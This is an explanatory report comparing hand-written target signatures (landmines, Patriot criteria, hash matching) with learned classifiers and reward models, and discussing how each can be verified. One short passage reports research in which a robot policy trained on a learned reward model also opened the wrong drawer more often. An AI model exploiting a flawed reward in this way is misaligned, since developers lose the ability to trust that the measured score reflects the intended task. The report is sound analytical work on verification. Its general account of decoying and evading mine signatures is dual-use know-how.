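# Verifying systems whose target concept is learned instead of physically specified

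## Two ways to tell a machine what to act on

Some machines act without a person approving each action. A landmine detonates under a vehicle, a missile-defence system fires at an object on its radar, and software on a social media platform blocks an upload before any user reports it. The builders of such a machine have in mind a kind of thing it should act on, such as enemy vehicles, incoming missiles or illegal images. The target concept is that idea as the people responsible for the machine understand it. A machine cannot apply an idea directly, so the builders have to turn it into something that works on sensor readings or files. One way is to write down a condition on quantities the machine can measure, such as weight, speed or radio frequency. The other is to collect examples, label them, and train a model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels, without anyone writing down a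 condition.

Engineers designed most checks for safety-critical machines around written conditions. Trained models now do a similar job to those conditions in content moderation and in training robots and language models, and arms-control specialists expect them to do so in weapons. It is not obvious which of the older checks still work for systems that use trained models.

### Target profiles

The most useful vocabulary for this problem comes from arms control, in the 2019 discussion paper *Target profiles* by Richard Moyes of the British non-profit Article 36. Moyes describes a process that all autonomous weapons share: sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, and the system applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. Those conditions fix the target profile, which is the set of sensor inputs that will make the system act, whatever produced them. The intended target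 set is the set of things that the designers or users want to hit. How far the two sets overlap varies a great deal from one weapon to another.

Landmines are the simplest example. In Article 36's illustration, an anti-personnel mine goes off when more than 10 kg presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when more than 150 kg does. (These figures are only indicative. *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast episode by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), gives the usual thresholds as 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines.) The 10 kg profile includes enemy soldiers, but also civilians, livestock and every car and lorry. The 150 kg profile includes fewer things, but a farmer's tractor is still one of them.

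The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", in the wording that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited at the treaty's 2019 review conference. The definition doesn't mention weight, which is all the mine's spring responds to. Designers use weight as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a person. The advocacy group Article 36 likewise treats every target profile as an approximation of somebody's intent.

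A written condition does not guarantee that a machine acts on the right things. Missile-defence systems have struck civilian aircraft that fit their profiles, as Minor and colleagues point out, and those profiles were much more refined than a weight threshold. Narrowing a profile further means it will miss real targets whose sensor readings do not quite fit. A crude profile covers more bystanders, so the commander has to choose carefully where and when to use the weapon.

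People can at least argue about a written condition. A commander who knows the threshold can work out what else in the area weighs more than 150 kg, even without knowing how the fuze works. Diplomats have also argued about such conditions. Article 36 recalls the negotiations over "sensitive fuzes" and "anti-handling devices", which might make a mine meant for vehicles respond to much the same things as one meant for people.

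### Training a classifier on labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a platform wants one that flags hate speech. The target concept initially exists in the platform's content policy, written in ordinary language, and in the understanding of the people who apply it. Staff collect many posts, and labellers mark each one 1 for hate speech or 0 for anything else.

The model is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a post, it computes a number p between 0 and 1. The training program compares p with the label and calculates a penalty, called the loss: −log p if the label is 1, and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0. For a post that the labeller marked 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction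 that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the same loss formula for a model that learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Finally, someone picks a cut-off, say 0.8, and the software removes any post with an output above it.

The finished system's target profile is every possible post that scores above 0.8. The profile is definite in the sense that anyone can run the software on a given post and get an answer, but no description of it is shorter than the model itself. The 0.8 cut-off is a position on a scale that the training process produced. Unlike the mine's 150 kg cut-off, it is not a measurement of anything in the post.

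Part of the target concept is now in the choice of posts, because a model is unlikely to learn a distinction that its examples never illustrate. Another part is in the labels, to the extent that the labellers understood the content policy and agreed about it. The weights hold whatever the training extracted from both, in a form that nobody can read directly. The written policy still exists, but in this procedure the program never processes it as a rule and works only from the posts and their 0/1 labels.

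### Training a reward model on comparisons

Some target concepts are hard even to label. Two people judging whether a chatbot's answer is good may use quite different standards, and one person's standards may drift over an afternoon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that choosing the better of two answers is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores behaviour. They then use the scores to train the policy, the model that writes the answers.

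In the common procedure, which Lambert describes in detail, raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developers take an existing language model and add a small output layer, so that it produces a single score for an answer instead of more text. They then assume a simple statistical link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a rater picks the first is

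1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted probability of one half of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's probability to about 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer was one point ahead and about 1.31 if it was one point behind. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss across all the comparisons.

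The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, unlike a weight in kilograms, which has a zero and a unit that anyone with scales can check. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading the raw score as an absolute value. Developers should instead check how well the model predicts comparisons kept out of training, whether its probabilities are accurate, and what happens when they use it.

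Here the target concept is implicit in the raters' choices, which are even further from a statement of what a good answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against treating these choices as ground truth, because raters follow instructions, are influenced by their culture and often work under time pressure, and reasonable raters may disagree. If enough raters reward confident answers that are wrong, the reward model will learn to score confidence as well as correctness, and the comparisons alone won't show that the developers wanted it to score only correctness.

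### The same job done both ways

The first pair of examples comes from weapons. For written conditions, Article 36 lists landmines that respond to weight, anti-armour munitions that respond to the shape of a heat source, torpedoes that respond to sound and counter-missile systems that respond to radar returns. A designer can also combine conditions. Minor and colleagues explain that an anti-missile system may require a certain radar signature together with a certain speed and direction. For a learned concept, engineers would collect images or radar returns of tanks, lorries and buses, label them, and train a classifier as described above.

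Such a recogniser could in principle tell a tank from a bus of the same weight, which no pressure plate can do, and some governments argue that more advanced processing will make weapons more precise. But Article 36 warns that with machine-learned recognition, it may be impossible for a person to find out which features of an object trigger the system, and the objects that trigger it wrongly may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. A commander can list the many things that can wrongly set off a mine, but nobody would know how to write such a list for a learned recogniser, even though it might well be shorter.

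The second pair comes from robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on one task, in which a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator tracks the position of every joint, so success can be written as an exact condition that the middle drawer opens by at least 54 mm. A second written condition detects one particular mistake, in which the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer, already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

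The learned counterpart is a reward model called Robometer. It receives eight frames of video and the instruction, and returns an estimated probability that the robot has succeeded. It never receives the joint positions. That is a disadvantage in a simulator, but such exact information is often unavailable on a real robot, which is much of the reason for training a reward model on images.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot without asking people to compare videos. Simple rules generated the comparisons. They ranked an expert's recording above a failed attempt at the same task, a recording that matches the instruction above one of some other task, and a clip that runs forwards above a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. For the expert recordings, a further rule assigned progress in proportion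 to elapsed time and counted the final frame as success. Because some operators had left the camera running after the task was over, the team sampled recordings from each source to find where the tasks ended.

People wrote quite explicit rules for Robometer, but those rules are for labelling recordings, and none of them mentions a drawer or a distance. The model had to learn from pictures what an open drawer looks like and which drawer an instruction refers to. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy on the model's scores, the robot opened the right drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong one more often.

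The third pair comes from content moderation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes hash matching in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). Software converts an image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of fingerprints of images already known to be harmful. Ofcom says the comparison can also catch similar versions of an image, so the condition has some tolerance built in. This written condition is unusual because it consists of recorded human judgments about individual images, with no definition of "illegal image" in terms of pixels. An auditor with lawful access could inspect the entries and dispute any of them.

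A database of known images cannot contain new ones, and the codes that the British government laid before Parliament in November 2026 treat the two cases separately. The minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), describes hash matching for known child sexual abuse material and "proactive technology" for images that nobody has previously identified. Neither it nor Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on the same decisions names the method for new images, but that method has to generalise from known cases to unknown ones, and a trained classifier is the obvious candidate. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the duty to look for new material would cover only content that users share publicly, and would begin in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

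The second method is hard for a regulator to specify exactly. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, observed that in an earlier proposal on detecting fraud and some other offences, Ofcom had described a qualitative process for evaluating and configuring the technology without prescribing any concrete parameters. Ofcom could have set a maximum error rate, but that would describe a system's performance over many images, rather than a condition that a single image meets or fails, such as matching a database entry.

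### Systems that mix the two

Many working systems combine written and learned parts. Luo and colleagues report that Robometer's training recipe stops an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, and gives the robot a fixed penalty for every step. Developers train language models on learned scores for qualities like style, and also on "verifiable rewards" in tasks where a correctness check can supply the reward. Lambert treats the two as parts of one process. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* foresees content platforms using hash matching alongside other proactive technology and human moderators, with people also reviewing material that the matching missed.

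When a system combines written rules with learned parts, a rule's reliability depends on what it applies to. If engineers program a weapon to switch itself off after an hour, the limit holds however badly the weapon's recogniser performs, because a clock measures the hour. The 0.6 limit in Robometer's recipe is just as explicit, but it applies to a learned score, so it can be no more reliable than that score.

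### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the system against. Validation means checking that both the system and its specification serve the purpose people had in mind.

Testers verify an anti-vehicle mine by putting loads on its pressure plate. The fuze must hold at 140 kg and fire at 160 kg, and they repeat the test in heat, in frost and after a long time in wet soil. Validating the mine means considering who drives along the road. A mine can pass every verification test and then destroy a school bus, and that would not be evidence of a faulty fuze. In the drawer task, a reading of the joint position verifies that the drawer has reached 54 mm, while validation covers whether 54 mm should count as "open". With hash matching,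 testers can verify that the software flags every file on the list, but someone else has to judge whether the list contains the right files.

A learned concept makes this division harder to apply, because it is unclear what the testers should verify the system against. The labelled examples are precise, but they don't settle what the system should do with a new input. The content policy covers new inputs, but its wording is too loose for a mechanical check. The trained model is both precise and complete, but checking it against itself can't reveal any errors.

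Testing is still possible, but the results are easy to over-read. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it targets armoured vehicles, the commander will be badly misled even if every test result is accurate. When the target profile is written down, somebody can catch the mistake by reading the condition, since "engine heat" plainly includes civilian cars. A learned profile has no written condition to check, so verification depends more on the tests.

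Some of the usual checks on a machine depend more than others on having a written condition for when it acts. Testers can't test just above and just below a threshold unless they know where it is, but a fence around a minefield works whatever the fuze responds to. Anyone who replaces a hand-specified signature, meaning a profile that engineers wrote as explicit conditions, with a learned concept has to check whether each of the old checks relied on the condition being written down.

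## How hand-written signatures are verified and how they fail

To verify a hand-specified signature, engineers write down what the system must do, work out how wrong its sensors can be, build the decision rule, and test the finished device against the requirement. If the device later does harm, investigators retrace these steps to find which one failed. An anti-vehicle mine with a 150 kg trigger is simple enough to illustrate every step. The error figures below are invented.

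### From a requirement to a test

The requirement "fire when more than 150 kg presses on the plate" is not yet usable, because no sensor measures weight exactly. If the fuze's reading can be off by up to 5 kg, a load of 147 kg can give any reading from 142 to 152 kg, and the mine may or may not fire. The engineers need to specify instead that the mine must not fire at 145 kg or less, must fire above 155 kg, and may do either in between.

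The 5 kg comes from an error budget, which lists every source of error in the load reading and sets a limit for each. Here the stiffness of the spring might account for 2 kg, temperature for another 2 kg, and rust and wear for 1 kg. If all three errors go the same way, the reading can be off by up to 5 kg. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead, which here gives √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 kg. That is a fair guide to a mine's usual error, but a mine with a soft spring on a hot day can exceed it, so engineers have to use the 5 kg for a requirement containing the word "must".

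If w is the true load and e is the error, the fuze fires when w + e > 150. Since e is always between −5 and 5, the fuze never fires at a load of 145 kg or less and always fires above 155 kg. This verifies the design on paper if the error budget is right. The tests then check whether real mines match the design.

Testers need only two loads because the rule is monotone, meaning that for any given error, adding weight can change "hold" to "fire" but never the reverse. A mine that holds at 145 kg would hold at any lower weight in the same conditions, and one that fires at just over 155 kg would fire at any higher weight. The error varies with conditions, so the testers repeat both loads in the conditions where the error budget puts the error at its extremes. They also test enough mines from the production line to catch a bad batch of springs. Together, these tests cover every weight outside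 the 10 kg band.

The engineers know the rule is monotone because a heavier load compresses a spring further, not because the tests prove it. If a very heavy load could bend the plate and jam it before the fuze fired, the inference from 155 kg to 5,000 kg would fail, so a few heavy loads are worth testing too.

Software testers use the same approach. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) quotes a classic recommendation to use test data "on and slightly off the domain boundary", where mistakes are most likely to show. If a programmer types a limit of 160 kg instead of 150 kg, tests at 50 kg and 1,000 kg will both pass, and only a load between 150 and 160 kg can expose the mistake.

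### Rules with several conditions

Many signatures combine several quantities. For example, a naval mine might fire when the magnetic field and the noise around it both exceed set thresholds. This rule is still monotone in each quantity, so testers can keep the noise well above its threshold while raising the field from just below its threshold to just above, then swap the roles of the two quantities.

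A missile-defence rule is more likely to set a range for each quantity, since an object can be too fast or too slow for a certain missile. If a rule had five ranges, testers could check both sides of all ten edges in 20 tests, keeping the other four quantities in the middle of their ranges each time. Trying every combination of ten values for each quantity would take 100,000 tests.

Programs can generate such tests automatically when the specification is precise enough. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a tool for Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states the required behaviour alongside the code. The tool divides the possible inputs into classes. For each class, it generates one test that leaves all variables free, then others that each set one variable to an edge of its permitted interval. For a list position, the edges are the first and last positions. If the specification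 sets no limit on a number, the tool uses arbitrary limits of −100 and 100.

Because the 20 tests check one edge at a time, they would all miss a bug that appears only when speed and descent angle are both extreme. Testers can look for such interactions in the code, and can measure how much of the code their tests have run, because the rule is a short program in which each quantity has a name. Learned classifiers are much harder to check this way. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) found that errors in the classifiers' boundaries are highly complicated and quite unlike the coding errors that boundary testing was designed to catch.

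A rule can pass every one of these tests and still have the wrong ranges.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

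Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that automatically classifies objects on its radar. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the Patriot battery. The criteria for this class included an object's flight profile and whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge from the battery to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code.

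The Tornado, the second of a pair, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. Its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The ministry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified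 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board found that the criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It said they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, gives a likely reason for the breadth. Armies place Patriot units all over the world, and the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics.

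The board also named seven other contributory factors:

- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice with false alarms.
- The battery was operating on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
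- Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The planners of the return route had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

On this evidence, the classification software followed its written criteria. A tester who fed it a track with that descent and no IFF reply would have expected the label "anti-radiation missile" and passed the result. The mistake was in the specification, because its criteria also fitted a friendly aircraft coming in to land with a failed transponder.

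When almost everything in the air is friendly, mistakes can make up a large share of engagements even if each friendly aircraft is very unlikely to fit the criteria. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, against nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, friendly aircraft may have come under observation millions of times. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But by Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

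### Tracing the fault to a written condition

The RAF board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, and it knew what kinds of condition Patriot applied, so it could go through the decision one condition at a time. The descent fitted the flight profile, and the missing reply fitted the IFF condition. The board could also say that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. It was less specific about the flight-profile criteria. The ministry's summary does not show that stricter criteria would have excluded this descent, although anyone with the recorder data and a proposed set of criteria could check whether they would have.

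A correction can be just as specific. Engineers can narrow a range of speeds or descent angles, list the missiles that the new range no longer covers, and repeat the boundary tests at the new edges. But the narrower criteria might miss a real enemy missile.

Hawley reports that, even before an accident occurred, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include warnings about it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites a finding by the military analyst Paul Scharre that testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding blames a development process that left most user feedback until the design was nearly complete and difficult to change. A written criterion makes a fault easier to find and describe, but it does not ensure that anyone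 corrects the fault.

Less than two weeks after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time an earlier step failed. According to Ding, when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles. An error budget like the mine's limits how far a reading of a real object can be from the true value, so it does not help when the object isn't there. Tightening the missile criteria might not have helped either, if the ghost moved like a real missile.

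A human order then made the false track more dangerous. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

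Even with written rules, investigators could not always trace a failure to its cause. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. In the Tornado case, Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. McCarthy goes further and rejects the search for a single cause. The thesis treats the accident as a failure of several controls that should have backed each other up, and points out that the battery relied on a single means of identifying friendly aircraft. Investigators could identify the criteria as one contributor, but correcting them would have left the others in place.

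Later testing supports that view. The army developed a new software version to fix many of the faults that the war had exposed. In that version's operational test, Hawley reports, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Those conditions included lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. The operators' training was also inadequate again.

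### Hiding from a signature and imitating one

The Tornado matched the missile criteria by accident, but enemies also try to exploit a signature deliberately, either by hiding a target from it or by making something else match it. Navies have done both for decades, because magnetic and acoustic mines detonate in response to quantities that a ship's crew can measure and partly control.

Degaussing cancels much of a ship's magnetic field by running electric current through coils in the hull, so the ship can pass closer to a mine before the field exceeds the mine's threshold. The National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) also recommends that warships keep below 5 to 10 knots in waters that may contain mines, to reduce their noise and the pressure changes they cause. If a mine does fire, however, the ship will be nearer and the explosion will do more damage. An early analysis for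 one planned class of destroyer concluded that the lower chance of setting off a mine was worth the risk of greater damage.

In influence minesweeping, a ship or helicopter tows a source that imitates a ship's magnetic field and sound, so that the mine explodes with no ship above it. One patent, *Device and method for neutralization of underwater mines*, describes a compact, expendable device that plays back a ship's magnetic and acoustic signatures. SAES, a Spanish maker of underwater electronics, is developing a system that works from an uncrewed boat and adds an electric field to these signals. Such devices can satisfy the mine's decision rule without looking anything like a ship. Missile decoys work in a similar way. Flares give off heat to draw heat-seeking missiles away, and chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, confuses radar.

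If a mine fires only when the magnetic field and the noise are both high enough, a ship can escape it by suppressing either one, but a sweep has to reproduce both to set it off. Adding a third condition would make the mine harder to fool with a sweep and easier for a real ship to evade. The designer can work this out in advance because the quantities in the rule are a complete list of what an enemy has to imitate. Repainting a ship or reshaping its superstructure won't fool a mine that has no sensor for either.

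The same list helps designers choose quantities that are hard to fake. A passing hull changes the water pressure beneath it, and magnetic and acoustic sweeps do not reproduce that change, so crews have to hunt pressure mines one by one, according to the National Research Council. But tidal currents and turbulence also change the pressure and can set off these mines with no ship nearby.

An enemy who obtains the list can use it too. The council describes specialists who recover mines and take them apart to learn their settings and firing mechanisms, so that sweeps can produce the right signals. *Exploitation of a ship's magnetic field signatures* (Holmes, 2006) covers both sides, from choosing the threshold at which a mine fires to reducing a ship's field and clearing the minefield. A rule simple enough for its designer to verify is also simple enough for an opponent to study, and a designer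 who relies on keeping it secret has to assume that nobody will ever recover a mine intact.

### The case that signatures are no safer

A sceptic could conclude from this record that written signatures offer little protection. Two Patriot engagements killed three coalition aircrew. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Designers had adapted the rules for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, where there was far more traffic and room for confusion. The rules were explicit in both systems, but that did not make them suitable for Patriot.

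Some other air-defence accidents that seem to support the sceptic are not evidence about written criteria. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for the rate of change of altitude, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings from different times. An engineer on the project had argued fiercely for such an indicator. The fault was in the requirements for the display, and a perfect target profile would not have corrected it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the role of the human operator in this case, the Patriot incidents, and the shooting down of two more airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in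 2020.

The problem persists. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how, in December 2024, the crew of a US cruiser fired on a friendly jet that the ship had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. The US Navy's investigation found a cascade of problems, and Janes reports that the navy identified many causes for this and three other incidents on the same deployment.

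A written rule can be badly wrong about the world, and a long programme of tests may not correct it. These cases don't show whether a learned recogniser would have done better, because none of them compares the two in the same airspace. A recogniser trained on radar tracks might have distinguished a landing Tornado from a missile. It might also have made unexpected mistakes, and the enormous number of friendly flights would have multiplied its rare errors, as it did Patriot's.

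The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the Patriot criteria could have been checked before the war. An officer with access to them could have asked whether a Tornado on the published approach to Ali Al Salem, with its IFF not working, would be classified as an anti-radiation missile. Answering would have taken the approach procedure, the list of conditions and perhaps an afternoon's work, without flying an aircraft or firing a missile.

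## The missing specification and attempts to write one

An officer checking the Patriot criteria could have worked through a list of conditions. A learned recogniser has no such list, so researchers have tried to write one for concepts such as "pedestrian" and "unsafe image". Most of these attempts state the requirement in terms of something other than pixels.

### Why "pedestrian" has no formula

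There are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and almost all of them are noise. A written condition for "pedestrian" would have to pick out every image that shows a person on foot, in any clothes, at any distance, in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a van. It could not rely on how many pixels change, because a cloud covering the sun changes nearly every pixel while the pedestrian is still there, and a child stepping out far down the road may change only a dozen.

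The mine's weight rule was easy to test because extra weight could only push the fuze towards firing. Brightening a pixel, by contrast, could make a picture look more like a person in a white coat or less like a person in a black one, depending on the other pixels.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that the problem is circular. They consider the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. To check this on a given image, the checker has to know whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are. A program that could work this out from the pixels without mistakes would already be the detector the engineers are trying to build.

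"Hateful" is harder still to specify. A list of banned words would flag a victim quoting an insult and miss a politely worded threat. The same text can be abuse when sent to a stranger and a joke between friends, so no condition on the text alone could be right. The correct label also depends on whose policy applies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the acceptability of an image as a relation between the image and the content policy. For example, a medical-education site may allow a nude photograph that a family service would block.

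### What developers have instead

Developers have a dataset, a labelling guide and a loss function instead of a specification. The dataset doesn't determine the correct output for new cases, and the labelling guide affects the model only through the labels people choose.

The loss function determines how much each mistake matters, usually by averaging over all examples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of pedestrians, and the model assigns a probability of only 0.001 that one of them, a picture of a child in the road, shows a pedestrian. The loss on that picture is 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. Raising the probability on all the other pictures from 0.900 to 0.901 would lower the average by 0.0011, which more than offsets the loss on the child's picture. Developers can give some examples extra weight, but they need to know in advance which ones need it.

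Developers then test the model on examples kept out of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from the same source. The mine's requirement, by contrast, ruled out firing at any load of 145 kg or less, regardless of the average load on the road.

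### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose engineers want a mine to learn to tell cars from tanks by weight alone. Their examples are cars of 1 to 2 tonnes, labelled 0, and tanks of 40 to 60 tonnes, labelled 1. Thresholds of 10 and 30 tonnes both classify every example correctly. They classify a 15-tonne bus differently, but testing more cars and tanks will never reveal this. A training program might well settle near 21 tonnes, halfway across the gap, but only because of how the program works, not because anyone decided how to classify buses.

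If the examples record a single quantity, such as weight, an engineer can see a gap in them and fill it by weighing some buses. A picture has thousands of quantities, so it is impossible to survey the gaps between examples.

Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, which is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts therefore can't be used to tell which pair of values is correct, but in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and under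 5% with the second.

They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The effect was smaller on photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, where the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary photographs.

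Later studies found the same pattern in systems closer to this report's cases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data. Pairs built on base models with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) measured how often retrained classifiers disagree about a given post. For example, if seven of ten equally accurate versions would remove a post and three would keep it, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, and whether the post stays up depends on which version the platform installed.

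Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights but with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the recordings. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection, where the copy with the lowest audiobook error rate had the highest.

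When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training set and made it more varied, the seed had less influence on most of their measures of how unequally the system served different groups of speakers. Training on the same recordings three times instead of once did not reduce the seed's influence.

The error budget limits how much two fuzes from the same drawing can differ at every load, but the seeds' close agreement on audiobooks did not limit how much they could disagree elsewhere. Testers therefore have to treat each retrained model as a new device, even if nobody has changed the data or the code. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) found in simulations of medical-imaging studies that comparing two designs also takes more evidence. A developer can choose among seeds by testing them on pixelated photographs or new accents, but somebody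 has to think of those tests first, which amounts to writing another piece of the specification by hand.

### When labellers disagree

The examples so far have had correct labels, but labellers can disagree. Suppose that six out of ten labellers call a post hate speech, and let p be the model's predicted probability that it is. If the developers train on all ten labels, the average loss on this post is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. If the software only removes posts with p above 0.8, this post stays up. If the developers take a majority vote first, the label is 1, training pushes p towards 1, and the software removes the post. A content policy is unlikely to specify which procedure to use, even though the choice determines whether the post is removed.

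Some disagreement comes from tired or careless labellers, and collecting more labels will average it out. But if the public itself is divided 60 to 40 about a post, 10,000 labels will only measure the division more precisely. Somebody has to decide whose judgment counts, which is a validation question that no test of the model can answer.

Comparisons hide disagreement even more. If half the raters strongly prefer answer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. A developer who looks only at the scores therefore cannot tell strong disagreement from indifference.

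A written policy reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Song and colleagues asked people to judge a benchmark's images under explicit content policies, without showing them the labels. Their answers matched the labels in 88% of cases on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. The mismatches could be human mistakes or wrong labels, and a separate audit found about 95% of the labels acceptable. If one test label in 20 is wrong, a perfect classifier will score 95%, and any classifier that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors.

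### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to write the requirement in terms of a simulator's settings. A driving simulator starts from a list of scene parameters, s, which might include the number of pedestrians, their positions, the road layout and the weather. From these it generates an image, g(s). Nobody has to find the pedestrians in the image, because s already contains their positions. If f(g(s)) is what the trained system does when it receives the image, the requirement has the form

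for every s, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds,

where Φ is a written condition such as "if s places a pedestrian in the car's path, the system brakes".

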